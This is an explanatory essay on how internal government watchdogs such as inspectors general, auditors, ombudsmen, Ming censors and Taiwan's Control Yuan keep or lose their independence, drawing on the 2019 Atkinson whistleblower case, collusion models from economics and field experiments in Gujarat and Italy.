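# Inspectors General, Auditors and Ombudsmen: How Watchdogs Inside Government Keep or Lose Their Independence

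## What a watchdog inside government is

An internal watchdog is an office within a state or organisation that inspects that same body and reports what it finds. Examples include the inspectors general of American government departments, national audit offices, ombudsmen, the censors of imperial China and the commissions through which communist parties discipline their own officials. Rulers and legislatures set up such offices because the people who run a programme cannot be relied on to report its failures. Garvey (2021), in *Congress's Authority to Limit the Removal of Inspectors General*, recounts that American lawmakers reasoned in 1978 that officials would not always come forward with evidence of failings in their own programmes, so the work should go to an "outsider" with no stake in them.

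Congress then gave this outsider an office inside the department. There, a watchdog can read the files and hear from the staff, but it also depends on people who have an interest in what it writes. A dispute in the American intelligence agencies, which began in 2019 and was still going on in 2026, shows both the access and the dependence.

### The Atkinson case

President Donald Trump nominated Michael Atkinson, who had spent about fifteen years at the Justice Department, as Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, and Atkinson took office in May 2018. The inspector general works in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the American spy agencies, and reports to the director.

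On 12 August 2019 someone working in the intelligence agencies brought Atkinson a complaint and asked to take it to Congress. The complainant alleged that Trump, in a phone call on 25 July, had pressed President Volodymyr Zelenskyy of Ukraine to help Trump's 2020 re-election campaign. The statute governing the office gave Atkinson fourteen days to decide whether the complaint "appears credible", a much lower standard than whether it is true.

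Atkinson took all fourteen days to review the complaint. On 26 August he wrote to the acting director, Joseph Maguire, that it was credible and an "urgent concern", the statutory term for a serious problem in an intelligence activity that involves classified information (Intelligence Community Inspector General, 2019). He also set out the complaint's weaknesses. The complainant had official access to the information and knew the subject, but had not heard the call, and there were some signs of political bias in favour of a rival candidate. Atkinson had not asked for the record of the call because he expected negotiations over access to run past the deadline. On 26 August he also sent the White House Counsel a request for the records and a notice to preserve them.

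Maguire then had seven days to forward the complaint to the House and Senate intelligence committees, with any comments of his own. He consulted the Justice Department instead, and its lawyers concluded that no statute required him to send it. An urgent concern has to relate to the funding, administration or operation of an intelligence activity under the director's authority, and the lawyers thought a president's alleged conduct on a phone call did not. Atkinson answered that foreign interference in American elections was clearly within the director's responsibilities. Trump had called such interference an "unusual and extraordinary threat" in a 2018 executive order, and the director had announced a new post for election threats six days before the call.

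Both readings are arguable, and the Justice Department's is probably closer to the statute's literal words. The bigger disagreement was over who got to decide. Atkinson thought the statute left the director no choice. He noted that even a complaint the inspector general found not credible had to go to the committees within the same seven days. Under Maguire's reading, an official who served under the president could stop a complaint about the president from reaching Congress.

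Atkinson's next steps were quite narrow. On 9 September he wrote to the House Intelligence Committee about the existence of a complaint. On 17 September the Intelligence Community Inspector General (2019) wrote again to report an "impasse", relying on a clause that requires him to tell the committees of any difference with the director that he cannot resolve. In that letter he accepted that the Justice Department's view bound him, but disagreed with it. He had asked for permission to tell the committee at least the general subject of the complaint, and had not received it. Maguire had personally assured the complainant of protection against reprisals, but Atkinson pointed out that this assurance was not legally enforceable. According to PBS's *Government intel watchdog won't comment on complaint of Trump making promise*, he thought Maguire was acting in "good faith", though not in line with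 past practice.

The committee's chairman published the letters on 19 September. Atkinson testified in closed hearings that day and again on 4 October. The transcripts stayed out of public view until the House Intelligence Committee announced their release in *Chairman Crawford Releases Transcripts from 2019 Hearings with Former ICIG Michael Atkinson* (2026). The administration handed over the complaint itself under pressure from both chambers. The House impeached Trump in December, and the Senate acquitted him in February 2020.

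On 3 April 2020 Trump notified Congress that he was removing Atkinson, saying he no longer had the "fullest confidence" in him. Atkinson replied that it was hard not to think the president had lost confidence in him because he had carried out his legal duties (CNN, *Former intelligence community watchdog addresses recent firing*, 2020). Trump did little to suggest another explanation when he told reporters that Atkinson had done a "terrible job" and "took a fake report and gave it to Congress".

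Six years later, in April 2026, Cohen, Perez and Lyngaas reported in *DNI Tulsi Gabbard sends criminal referral over Trump's 2019 impeachment* that Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, had asked the Justice Department to investigate the complaint and Atkinson's handling of it. Such referrals rarely target an inspector general. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House committee, predicted that this one would fail in court but still frighten off future whistleblowers.

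In the ODNI's *DNI Tulsi Gabbard Exposes Conspiracy Used by Congress to Impeach President Trump* (2026), Gabbard accused Atkinson of interviewing only four people, relying on second-hand and politically biased testimony, never requesting the call record during his review and ignoring the Justice Department. Atkinson had already told Maguire in August 2019 that the complainant's knowledge was second-hand, that there were signs of bias and that he had not sought the record. The charge of ignoring the Justice Department fits poorly with his letter of 17 September, in which he withheld even the subject of the complaint because the Department's view bound him.

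Some of the material counts against the 2019 inquiry. The complainant had not told Atkinson's investigators about an earlier approach to Democratic committee staff, and Atkinson's testimony that he "never considered the whistleblower to be politically biased" is hard to reconcile with his letter. But Gabbard faulted him for not completing an investigation, although the statute gave him two weeks to judge whether a complaint appeared credible.

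### Closeness and dependence

The complaint reached Atkinson because he worked inside the government. He could lawfully receive classified material, the law let employees send complaints to Congress through his office, and he had a statutory right to the agencies' records. An employee who took the same material to a newspaper would have risked prosecution.

The inspector general depended on others in the executive branch for every later step. Maguire had to forward the complaint, the Justice Department's lawyers had final authority within the branch to interpret the law, the White House held the record of the call, and the president could dismiss the inspector general. Moving the office out of the executive branch would reduce most of this dependence, but the office would probably also lose the access that made it worth complaining to. No arrangement eliminates this trade-off, though some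 handle it much better than others.

The watched body is the department, official or company that a watchdog inspects. The overseer is whoever the watchdog answers to, such as a ruler, a party leadership, a parliament or a company board. Capture means that the watchdog serves the interests of the body it watches. It draws little attention, because nobody needs to dismiss an inspector who has stopped finding problems.

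The danger is greatest when the official who oversees a watchdog also heads the body it watches, as has been the case for the intelligence inspector general. In May 2025 the inspector general's office received a complaint about Gabbard herself, alleging that a highly classified report had been restricted for political purposes, which she denies. Christopher Fox, who became inspector general in October 2025, outlined the complaint in a letter to the intelligence committees. Gabbard's own office made the letter public, KRDO reported.

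Gabbard accused Atkinson of using his office to help the president's opponents, which is almost the reverse of capture. Whether or not the accusation is true, a watchdog can fail in this way too, and that is the best argument for letting somebody supervise and remove watchdogs.

### Courts, legislatures, the press and managers

Courts also check officials, but a court must wait for someone to bring a case, and the parties must obey its order. An American inspector general can open an inquiry without being asked, but can only make recommendations. As Garvey notes, inspectors general can neither compel nor prohibit anything their agency does.

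A legislature can change the law or cut off money, but it depends on the executive for much of what it knows about the executive, as the House committee found in September 2019. Journalists have the same problem and fewer powers, though they may publish what they like. An inspector general has a legal right to timely access to all records available to the agency and to prompt access to the agency's head and staff. The inspector general can also issue subpoenas to people and firms outside the federal government.

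Watchdogs and ordinary managers can be hard to tell apart, because managers also supervise and investigate their subordinates. But a manager is responsible for how the programme turns out, and so has a reason to want it to look good. American law separates the two jobs by forbidding agencies to give inspectors general any responsibility for operating programmes. A federal appeals court likewise held in 1993 that an inspector general who took over an agency's regulatory compliance work would lose the independence and objectivity that the office exists to provide.

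### Five kinds of watchdog

An inspector general heads an audit and investigation office inside a single department or agency. More than seventy work under the US Inspector General Act of 1978. Each answers to both the agency's head and Congress, and must keep both "fully and currently informed" about problems.

A supreme audit institution is a country's highest public auditor. It examines how the whole government spends money and usually answers to parliament. The Lima Declaration, the profession's founding statement of principles, states that these institutions can do their work only if they are independent of the bodies they audit.

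An ombudsman investigates people's complaints against public bodies and can usually recommend remedies but not order them. Most national ombudsmen answer to parliament, though some are appointed by the government whose offices they investigate.

A censor here means an imperial official who inspected other officials and could accuse them before the throne. Censors answered to the emperor, so provincial governors had reason to fear them, but they were vulnerable whenever the emperor disliked what they reported.

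A control commission is a body through which a ruling communist party disciplines its own members and officials. It answers to the party's leaders, who are the most powerful people it might have reason to investigate.

The auditor and the parliamentary ombudsman have an overseer outside the executive they inspect. Censors and control commissions serve the leaders of the hierarchy they police, so they can be powerful against everyone below those leaders but have little power over the leaders themselves. The American inspector general has one overseer inside the executive and one outside it, and Atkinson's troubles began when the two wanted opposite things.

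### Six parts of the arrangement

*The Case for More Independent and Effective Inspectors General* (Eichenthal, Lang and Feldman, 2026) traces an inspector general's independence to the legal rules on appointment, removal, budget and reporting, and to informal support from politicians, the press and the public. Access to information and what happens after a report also matter to independence.

The overseer comes first because it usually controls several of the others, and removal comes next. Garvey quotes the Supreme Court's remark that a subordinate "must fear" and obey whoever can remove him. A removal protection is any rule that limits when or how an official can be removed, from a duty to give notice up to a requirement of proven misconduct. Atkinson's protection was at the weak end, requiring thirty days' notice to Congress, with reasons.

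Access means what the watchdog may see and how soon. Atkinson had a formal right of direct access to records, but he went without the most important record in the case because arguing for it would have taken longer than his deadline allowed.

Resources and leadership cover the budget, the staff and the choice of who runs the office, including who runs it while the post is empty. When Atkinson left, Tom Monheim became acting head, a temporary role filled without the usual appointment procedure.

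Consequences are whatever follows a finding. Most watchdogs cannot give orders, so someone else has to act, as the House of Representatives did in 2019.

Outside support comes from a constituency, meaning people beyond the watched body who value the watchdog's work and can make an attack on it damaging to the attacker. PBS's *Trump fires watchdog who handled Ukraine complaint* reported that Michael Horowitz, the Justice Department's inspector general and chair of the inspectors general's council, publicly praised Atkinson's integrity. Senators of both parties demanded a fuller explanation, but Atkinson did not get his job back. Eichenthal and colleagues think this kind of support has weakened since 1978, with the decline of newspapers and the collapse of cooperation between the parties in Congress.

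### Formal and practical independence

A watchdog's formal independence is what the law grants it, while its practical independence is what it can do without interference. The thirty-day rule for removing inspectors general shows how much the two can differ. In a letter of 8 April 2020, included in the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Following ICIG Removal, Peters Joins Bipartisan Call to Safeguard Inspector General Independence*, senators reminded Trump that the law required written reasons at least thirty days before a removal. Trump had said only that he had lost confidence in Atkinson, the intelligence community's inspector general, and had reportedly already put him on administrative leave.

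The White House Counsel (2020) replied on 26 May that the law required only notice followed by thirty days of leave. President Barack Obama had removed Inspector General Gerald Walpin in the same manner and in similar words, and a federal appeals court had held that the wording met the "minimal statutory mandate". Given that precedent, the White House had the stronger legal argument. Atkinson formally remained inspector general until 3 May, but he lost the use of the office on 3 April, so any objection Congress raised in between came after he had stopped doing the job.

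Inspectors general can also have more independence in practice than the law gives them. Agency heads have "general supervision" over them, but Garvey notes that courts have at times described that supervision as nominal. New presidents long left inspectors general in place, although the law allowed their removal, until Trump dismissed seventeen on one night in January 2025.

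## Who chooses and pays the watchdog: theory and experiments

An inspector who finds evidence of wrongdoing can report it or keep quiet, and the people under inspection can usually offer something in return for silence. Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985; revised journal version 1986) gave economists a way to analyse this choice. In its three-level hierarchy, an agent does the work, a supervisor watches the agent, and a principal employs them both but sees less than the supervisor does. Tirole's examples range from a government, its defence department and a contractor to a restaurant owner, a maître d' and a waiter. Inside government, the watched body is the agent, the watchdog is the supervisor and the overseer is the principal.

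### Buying silence

Tirole considered a factory worker who makes parts, some of them faulty. The owner cannot tell good parts from bad at delivery, so a production engineer checks a sample and reports the number of faults. If the worker and the engineer cannot make secret deals, the owner only needs to pay the engineer a flat salary. The engineer then earns the same whatever number he or she reports, and has no reason to lie.

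Secret deals between the worker and the engineer ruin this solution. The worker loses pay for every fault the engineer reports, so the worker gains by giving the engineer part of that money to report fewer. An engineer on a flat salary loses nothing by agreeing. Tirole showed that in the extreme case, where the owner observes only that the parts arrived, no payment to the engineer can buy useful information, and the owner does better not to hire one.

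Tirole expected most of these side payments to take forms other than cash. He drew on the French sociologist Michel Crozier, who had found that foremen in a Paris accounting agency and in the state tobacco monopoly usually sided with their workers and told their superiors little. A later paper on regulators, *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988), lists other inducements, including the hope of a job in the regulated industry, personal friendships, and an industry's willingness not to criticise the agency in public. An inspector who works alongside the people under inspection is open to most of these inducements, and the promise of avoiding conflict with colleagues is particularly hard to outlaw.

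### The reporting condition

The three levels in Laffont and Tirole's model are a regulated firm, a regulatory agency and Congress. The agency sometimes finds proof that the firm could produce more cheaply than it admits. If Congress learns this, it can pay the firm less, so the firm wants the agency to hide the proof. Economists call such evidence "hard" because the agency can hide it but cannot forge it.

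Let S be the firm's stake, meaning what it loses if the watchdog reports, and let R be the extra reward that the watchdog receives for reporting. Bribery wastes money. The parties risk prosecution, they have to keep the arrangement secret, and a lavish dinner is usually worth less to the guest than it costs the host. So suppose that the firm must spend 1 + k dollars to give the watchdog one dollar's worth of benefit. The firm will spend no more than S, which means that the watchdog can receive at most S / (1 + k). The watchdog therefore reports when

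R > S / (1 + k)

For example, a contractor might stand to lose 120,000 dollars if an inspector reports an overcharge. If k is 0.5, a favour worth one dollar to the inspector costs the contractor 1.50 dollars, so the best possible offer is worth 80,000 dollars to the inspector. A reward of 50,000 dollars for reporting is then too small, but 90,000 is enough. If tighter rules on gifts and later employment raise k to 2, the same favour costs 3 dollars, the best offer falls to 40,000, and the reward of 50,000 is enough.

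Rewards cost public money, and Laffont and Tirole concluded that Congress would also reduce the potential gain from bribery by giving the firm weaker incentives to cut its costs. Strong incentives create the profits that a firm would bribe the agency to protect. The possibility of corruption leaves the public paying for a less efficient firm, even though nobody in the model pays a bribe. A lack of bribery cases therefore doesn't show that a government's precautions are unnecessary.

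Tirole also argued in his earlier paper that people who work together for a long time find it easier to enforce secret deals. He thought this helped to explain why organisations bring in consulting firms and why states keep independent corps of civil servants who move between posts. The drawback is that a newly arrived inspector knows less about the organisation.

The condition covers only concealment, so it doesn't apply to a watchdog who overstates weak evidence, which is roughly what Gabbard accused Atkinson of doing. It also fits poorly when a finding depends on judgement, as when Atkinson had to decide whether a complaint "appears credible".

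### An internal auditor and an occasional outsider

Kofman and Lawarree (1993), in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, studied shareholders who use auditors' reports to control a manager. They showed that punishing wrongdoing more heavily makes it more expensive to keep the auditor honest, because the manager will pay more to escape a heavier punishment. In the contractor's case, with k back at 0.5, doubling the loss to 240,000 dollars doubles the best offer to 160,000. Kofman and Lawarree found that shareholders should stop short of maximum deterrence even if audits are free and punishments have no upper limit.

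They then compared internal auditors, who cost nothing but may collude, with external auditors, who cost money but never collude. The best contract may use both, with external audits done at random.

The contractor example shows why this can work. Suppose an outside auditor re-examines one case in four and always finds what the inspector hid. The contractor now expects to save 90,000 dollars from the inspector's silence instead of 120,000, so its best offer drops from 80,000 to 60,000. If the inspector also faces a penalty of 100,000 when the auditor exposes the deal, the inspector's expected loss from taking the offer is 25,000. Any reward above 35,000 is then enough to get the inspector to report, and the government pays for the outside auditor in only one case in four.

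An inspector general and a supreme audit institution could work together in roughly this way. But the argument depends on Kofman and Lawarree's assumption that the external auditor never colludes. They later dropped the assumption and studied two auditors who might both take bribes.

Khalil and Lawarree (2006) studied overseers who cannot commit in advance to auditing, and their result is bleaker. An auditor whose independence is fairly easy to compromise can be useless, and even very stiff penalties for fraud don't make the audit worth having. They used this result to explain why people want independent external auditors. The lack of commitment seems more realistic for governments, where an overseer can promise regular inspections and then lose interest.

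### Threats

The risk of losing a job can silence a watchdog, just as a favour can. Atkinson lost his job, and nobody is known to have offered him a bribe.

Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella (2006), in *Plata o Plomo?*, added punishment to the economics of influence. The title, "silver or lead", is the choice that Colombian drug cartels gave to judges and officials. The threats in their model can also be lawsuits or smear campaigns. An official with wage w who accepts a bribe b bears a cost c, which may be a bad conscience or the risk of detection. An official who refuses suffers a punishment p. The official accepts if

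w + b − c ≥ w − p

The wage cancels out, leaving b ≥ c − p. If the corrupt act costs the official 50 and the threatened harm would cost 30, a bribe of 20 is enough. Threats therefore reduce the bribe needed, and they can take few resources to use because they have to be carried out only when an official refuses.

A similar condition can describe a watchdog who might be dismissed. It is a simplification for illustration, and none of these economists published it in this form. The watchdog reports when

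R + O > F + d × C

R is again the reward for reporting. O is outside standing, the value to the watchdog of respect and support from people outside the office. F is the value of the favours the watchdog gives up by reporting. The last term multiplies d, the probability that a report leads to dismissal, by C, the harm to the watchdog from dismissal through lost salary and a damaged career.

Suppose that R is 10,000 dollars, O is 30,000, F is 15,000 and C is 200,000. The left side is then 40,000. If the chance of dismissal is 5 per cent, the right side is 15,000 plus 10,000, or 25,000, and the inspector reports. If the chance rises to 20 per cent while the bribe and the evidence stay the same, the right side is 15,000 plus 40,000, or 55,000, and the inspector stays silent. The two sides are equal at 12.5 per cent.

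Effective protection against removal lowers d. The effect of pay depends on who can dismiss the watchdog. A high salary, paid regardless of what the reports contain, gives the watchdog more to lose from dismissal, so it raises C but not R. This helps when the overseer is honest, because the watchdog will fear being caught in a cover-up, but it could make the watchdog more timid if the overseer dislikes honest reports.

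Some evidence from Italy suggests that people who can no longer bribe officials turn to threats. Italian law gives mayors and other municipal executives 28.6 per cent more monthly pay once a town passes 5,000 residents. The American Economic Association's *Curbing the influence of criminals on public officials* (2026) describes how Massimo Pulejo and Pablo Querubín compared towns just above and just below that threshold. Higher pay reduced corrupt procurement, but between 2014 and 2020 criminal groups were 6.3 percentage points more likely to target executives in the towns just above the threshold. Watchdogs who are harder to bribe probably face more threats too, but the figure doesn't apply to them because the study covered politicians threatened by criminals, not inspectors threatened by their superiors.

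Threats also affect who wants the job. In Dal Bó and colleagues' model, an official threatened by a group ends up with the equivalent of their wage minus the threatened punishment (w − p), whether or not they give in. Able people with better prospects elsewhere then don't apply. Dal Bó and colleagues found that legal immunity protects honest officials from harassment but makes corrupt ones harder to catch, so it reduces corruption mainly where the courts are weak. Removal protections involve much the same trade-off, since they also keep bad watchdogs in office.

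### When the overseer is the person under inspection

Tirole, and later Kofman and Lawarree, assumed that the principal in the hierarchy wants the truth. Laffont and Tirole admitted that a benevolent Congress was "clearly an oversimplification". For a watchdog inside government, the assumption can be much worse than an oversimplification, because the person who can dismiss the watchdog may be the person it is investigating.

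Atkinson was in this position in 2019. An overseer who is under investigation doesn't want to reward a report and may punish it, so R can be negative. The overseer also decides how likely dismissal is and can do a lot to make it harm the watchdog, for example by attacking the watchdog's reputation afterwards. Better incentives can't solve this problem if the overseer who would have to introduce them doesn't want the report.

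Removal protections are hard to justify in a model with an honest principal. Laffont and Tirole noted that restricting a benevolent Congress could only reduce welfare in their setting. An honest overseer would dismiss only bad watchdogs, so a rule that got in the way would only do harm. The case for such a rule therefore depends on how likely the overseer is to be dishonest. People can agree on all the economics and still disagree about the law because they differ on whether to trust a president to dismiss only bad inspectors.

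As a partial solution, Laffont and Tirole suggested treating the agency and the members of its congressional oversight committee as a single colluding group, and the rest of the legislature as the principal. This only moves the honest party up a level, and at the top of a government there is no higher level. Tirole's list of hierarchies included one in which voters are the principal and the government is the supervisor, but voters cannot read an inspector's files or set an inspector's pay.

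### Auditors of factories in Gujarat

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested what happens when industrial plants stop choosing and paying their own auditors. They worked for two years in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants chose and paid private auditors to measure their pollution. An auditor who filed an unwelcome report could expect to lose the client.

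The experiment covered 473 plants. About half, the control group, carried on as before. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent agencies repeated a random selection of the measurements. In the second year, the randomly assigned auditors also received a bonus for accuracy.

Auditors under the old system systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true level was typically higher. For particulates, they reported that 7 per cent of plants were over the limit, while independent measurements showed that 59 per cent were. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit. The plants responded by cutting their emissions by about a fifth of a standard deviation.

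This is strong evidence that an auditor's report depends on who hires and pays the auditor. Plants did not choose whether to join the new system, and the researchers could check the reports against independent measurements that were close to the truth. Each part of the reform also has a counterpart in the theory. Random assignment and central payment meant that a plant could no longer offer an auditor next year's business as a favour. The repeat measurements served as the occasional external audit that Kofman and Lawarree recommended, and the bonus was a reward for reporting.

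But Duflo and colleagues introduced most of these changes as a package, so their results can't show how much each one contributed. A government that copied only the random assignment might get a much smaller effect. Pollution is also easier to check than most of what an inspector general investigates, because a second team can remeasure a chimney more easily than it can repeat an inquiry into whether an official abused a position.

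The result is hard to apply to governments mainly because the factories had no power over the people who ran the new system. A plant manager could not dismiss an assigned auditor, cut the central pool or cancel the repeat measurements. A minister under investigation may be able to do the equivalent of all three. The Gujarat experiment supports the theory when, as the theory assumes, the overseer wants accurate reports and is independent of the party being watched.

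### Auditors of town halls in Italy

Italy offers a test in which the auditors check politicians. Mayors used to choose the auditors of their municipal budgets and could reappoint them. Accounting Today's *Study finds selecting auditors randomly leads to financial improvement* called this a "quasi-patronage" system. In 2011, as part of an austerity package, the national government had auditors drawn at random instead.

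The new rule reached each municipality only when its current auditor's term ran out, so some switched earlier than others. In *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, Vannutelli (2022) used this timing to compare the change in a municipality's finances after the switch with the change over the same period in municipalities that were still waiting. This method, difference-in-differences, removes effects common to all municipalities, such as those of the recession or the rest of the austerity package. It assumes that the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel. That is plausible here, since the expiry date of an auditor's term had little obvious connection with the state of the budget, but it is a weaker basis than Gujarat's random assignment of plants.

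Vannutelli found that the lottery broke the connections between auditors and mayors. Municipalities then improved their net surpluses and repaid more debt. The improvement lasted and came mostly from a greater capacity to raise taxes. The effects were significantly larger where the risk of capture had been highest before the reform, as one would expect if captured auditors had been part of the problem.

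The effects were also larger where the auditors had more expertise, which Vannutelli took as a sign of a possible trade-off between bias and information. A mayor who chooses an auditor may pick a friend, but may also pick somebody who knows the town and its accounts. A lottery stops the mayor from picking a friend but can lose that knowledge, so it works best when the pool is well qualified. Italy's results suggest that for municipal budgets, the gain in independence outweighed any loss of knowledge.

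Surpluses and debt repayments were the national government's goals, and residents who paid more tax may not have shared them. Unlike the repeated measurements in Gujarat, the fiscal results also don't show directly that the auditors' reports became more truthful. An auditor without ties to the mayor might have improved the budget by giving better advice or by making the mayor more cautious.

Still, Vannutelli's study is much closer to the problem of a watchdog inside government. The people being audited were elected politicians who had previously picked their own auditors, and taking that power away made a difference. The reform was possible because Italy's national government had authority over the mayors and wanted tighter budgets. The mayors could not repeal the rule or dismiss an auditor for having been chosen at random.

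A president or prime minister has no such superior. A government with a majority in parliament could abolish a lottery that produced unwelcome inspectors, or ignore it if nobody enforced it. The method also needs roughly interchangeable candidates, who are available for municipal accounting jobs but hardly for the head of a national audit office. A government could more easily use a lottery lower down, for example to assign inspectors to ministries, but its leaders would still have to accept the results.

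## Watchdogs that answer to the ruler: China's censorate and Taiwan's Control Yuan

Chinese emperors employed censors for some two thousand years, until the last dynasty fell in 1912. Censors inspected other officials and were also supposed to tell the emperor when he was wrong, a duty known as remonstrance, but no superior could protect them from him.

Charles Hucker (1966), in *The Censorial System of Ming China*, traced the censors' two duties to different schools of thought. Surveillance came from the Legalists, who advised rulers to trust no official, and remonstrance came from the Confucians, who held that a loyal minister owed the ruler honest criticism. An emperor had obvious reasons to want his officials watched, but he also had to put up with the censors' criticism of him.

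### The censorate under the Ming

In 1380 the founder of the Ming dynasty (1368–1644) abolished the censorate he had inherited, and two years later he rebuilt it. Its two chiefs ranked with the heads of ministries, but 110 investigating censors did most of the work, and they held the seventh of nine ranks, the same rank as a county magistrate. Supervising secretaries, also junior, worked in six offices that each watched one ministry, and they could return an imperial order for reconsideration. People called both groups the "speaking officials".

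Most investigating censors had passed the highest civil service examination, and many had already governed a county. They could write to the emperor without their chiefs' permission, even to accuse those chiefs. Impeachment meant sending the emperor a written accusation, not holding a trial. The emperor could ignore the accusation, order an inquiry or punish the accused.

The most powerful junior censors were the regional inspectors, who each spent about a year touring a province. The censorate nominated two candidates for each tour and the emperor picked one. The inspector checked prisons, granaries and accounts, reviewed court cases, heard complaints and graded the local officials. He settled small matters himself and referred large ones to the emperor. His reports could end the career of a governor several ranks above him.

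### Why junior men on short tours

The combination of low rank and great power was deliberate and much older than the Ming. Han dynasty inspectors held a salary grade of 600 but supervised governors graded at 2,000. After the court raised the inspectors' rank, a minister called Zhu Bo objected in 5 BC. He argued that low rank and generous rewards had made inspectors eager to prove themselves, and that highly ranked inspectors of ordinary ability would merely protect their positions.

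This is close to the economists' reasoning about dismissal. A junior censor had less to lose than a minister and could hope for rapid promotion if he did well. But the emperor controlled promotions, so a censor had a reason to accuse a governor and none to criticise the emperor.

Gu Yanwu, a scholar who lived through the fall of the Ming, defended the one-year tours in his *Record of Daily Knowledge*. He thought magistrates should stay in a post for a long time but inspectors should not, because familiarity breeds abuses and people lose their fear of the law. Tirole made much the same point about long relationships three centuries later. The drawback of short tours was also the same, since an inspector with a year to cover a whole province must have relied heavily on local clerks, and often on the officials he was grading.

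The one real advantage of dependence on the emperor was that he could clean up the censorate itself. In 1428 the Xuande Emperor found that its chief, Liu Guan, was corrupt, and replaced him with Gu Zuo, who soon removed or demoted about thirty censors. Hucker studied this period, 1424 to 1434, alongside the far more violent years from 1620 to 1627. The formal rules were much the same in both periods, and the main difference was the emperor and the people around him.

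### Hai Rui criticises the emperor

Hai Rui wrote the most famous remonstrance of the Ming early in 1566, when he was a secretary in the Ministry of Revenue, a middling post of the sixth rank. Censors had a special duty to speak, but officials like him who were not censors could also address the throne.

The Jiajing Emperor had largely stopped holding court more than twenty years earlier, and spent much of his time on Daoist rituals meant to prolong his life. Hai Rui criticized him for this in writing, and also accused him of wasting money on building, neglecting his family and listening to flatterers. He made a pun on the name of the reign to say that every household had been cleaned out, and added that people had long thought the emperor was in the wrong.

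The official *Ming History*, completed in the eighteenth century, describes what happened next, perhaps with some embellishment. The emperor threw the document down and ordered his attendants to seize Hai Rui before he could escape. A eunuch replied that Hai Rui did not intend to escape, since he had already bought a coffin and said goodbye to his family. The emperor picked the document up again and kept it for months. He compared Hai Rui to Bi Gan, a legendary minister whom a wicked king had killed for his honesty, but protested that he himself was not that king.

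The emperor eventually had Hai Rui imprisoned. Judicial officials recommended death, but the emperor neither approved the sentence nor released him. A colleague who asked for Hai Rui's release received a hundred strokes and was also imprisoned. The emperor died in January 1567, and the new government freed Hai Rui and gave him back his post.

Hai Rui's office did little to protect him. The senior grand secretary, Xu Jie, spoke up for him, and an execution would have been embarrassing because everyone at court would have compared the emperor to the king who killed Bi Gan. That restraint was real but unreliable. In 1524 the same emperor had ordered the beating of well over a hundred officials who protested together about the honours he wanted for his late father, and at least sixteen died. Hai Rui was also lucky that the emperor was dying by the time he offended him.

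### Yang Lian accuses Wei Zhongxian

Yang Lian formally had a much stronger position. In 1624 he was a vice censor-in-chief, close to the top of the censorate, and his target, the eunuch Wei Zhongxian, was a palace servant. But Wei controlled the palace's secret police and had the trust of the Tianqi Emperor, who was eighteen and left most of the government's paperwork to others.

In July Yang Lian wrote an indictment accusing Wei of twenty-four crimes, including issuing orders in the emperor's name, driving out senior ministers, causing deaths in the imperial household and drilling armed eunuchs inside the palace. He planned to present it in person at the morning audience, but the palace cancelled that day's audience. Fearing a leak if he waited, he handed it in through the usual channel, which ran through the eunuchs.

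Wei therefore had time to prepare. He went to the emperor in tears and offered to give up the secret police, while the emperor's former nurse pleaded for him. According to the *Ming History*, the eunuch who read the indictment aloud left out the worst parts. The emperor comforted Wei and rebuked Yang Lian.

Yang Lian decided to try again face to face. Wei kept the emperor away from court for three days, and when the emperor appeared, several hundred eunuchs with armour under their robes lined the steps. Officials on Yang Lian's side of the hall had orders not to speak.

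More than seventy officials sent in accusations of their own. Wei answered by having one of them, Wan Jing of the Ministry of Works, beaten so badly that he died. In the autumn Yang Lian lost his post. The following year Wei's men arrested him on an invented charge of taking bribes from a disgraced general, and tortured him to death in prison. Five other officials arrested in the same case also died. Wei kept his power until the emperor died in 1627. The next emperor banished him, and he hanged himself.

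Yang Lian's high rank did not help him, because his only power was to inform the emperor, and Wei controlled what the emperor heard. Atkinson had a milder version of this problem with Maguire in 2019. The support of seventy officials did not help Yang Lian either, because the emperor could dismiss them at will, just as he could dismiss Yang Lian.

People outside the government had slightly more effect. When Wei's guards came to Suzhou in 1626 to arrest Zhou Shunchang, a popular former official, a crowd attacked them and killed at least one. Zhou still died in prison and the government executed five townsmen, but the guards reportedly became reluctant to leave the capital.

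### Impeachment as a weapon

Yang Lian belonged to the Donglin group, a network of officials who wanted to restore moral standards in government and to put their friends in important posts. John Dardess's *Blood and History in China* (2002) treats them as a faction as well as victims. Every six years the court reviewed all officials in the capital. Donglin's opponents used the review of 1617 to force its members out, and Donglin did the same to them in 1623.

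Censors were useful in these fights because their accusations could hurt a rival even without proof. Ming regulations required them to give dates and facts and threatened punishment for false charges, but an old tradition let them act on hearsay. By custom, an accused official stayed at home and offered to resign, so even a weak charge could stop him from working.

As a governor in 1569 and 1570, Hai Rui pressed rich landowners, among them the family of his old protector Xu Jie, to return land they had taken from poorer neighbours. A supervising secretary accused him of misgovernment, and he lost the post within months. Ray Huang's *1587, a Year of No Significance* (1981) portrays him as a less straightforward hero than the legend does, a man whose personal honesty could not make up for the weakness of the system he worked in.

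The careers of Wei's supporters are worse for the censorate's reputation. The head of the censorate, a Donglin man, had accused the censor Cui Chengxiu of corruption on an inspection tour. Cui ran to Wei for protection and later headed the censorate himself. The censorate kept sending in accusations throughout, which is unusual for a captured office, but now they served Wei.

### Sun Yat-sen's fifth power

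Sun Yat-sen, the revolutionary who became the first president of the Chinese republic, thought the censorate was worth keeping even without an emperor. In 1906 he proposed a constitution with the usual executive, legislature and judiciary, plus a fourth branch to examine candidates for public office and a fifth to supervise officials. Western parliaments held the power to supervise officials, which Sun called the control power, and he feared that they would use it to bully the executive.

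The Control Yuan, or control branch, opened in 1931 under Sun's party, the Kuomintang (KMT), and moved to Taiwan after the KMT lost the civil war in 1949. The mainland eventually set up a National Supervisory Commission that works under the Communist Party.

Under the 1947 constitution, provincial and city councils elected the Control Yuan's members. That gave them a source of authority outside the central government, but critics complained that candidates could buy votes cheaply in such small councils. Amendments in 1992 replaced election with nomination by the president and approval by the National Assembly, a separate elected body. In 2000 the legislature took over the power of approval. The Control Yuan now has 29 seats with six-year terms, and its members must remain nonpartisan.

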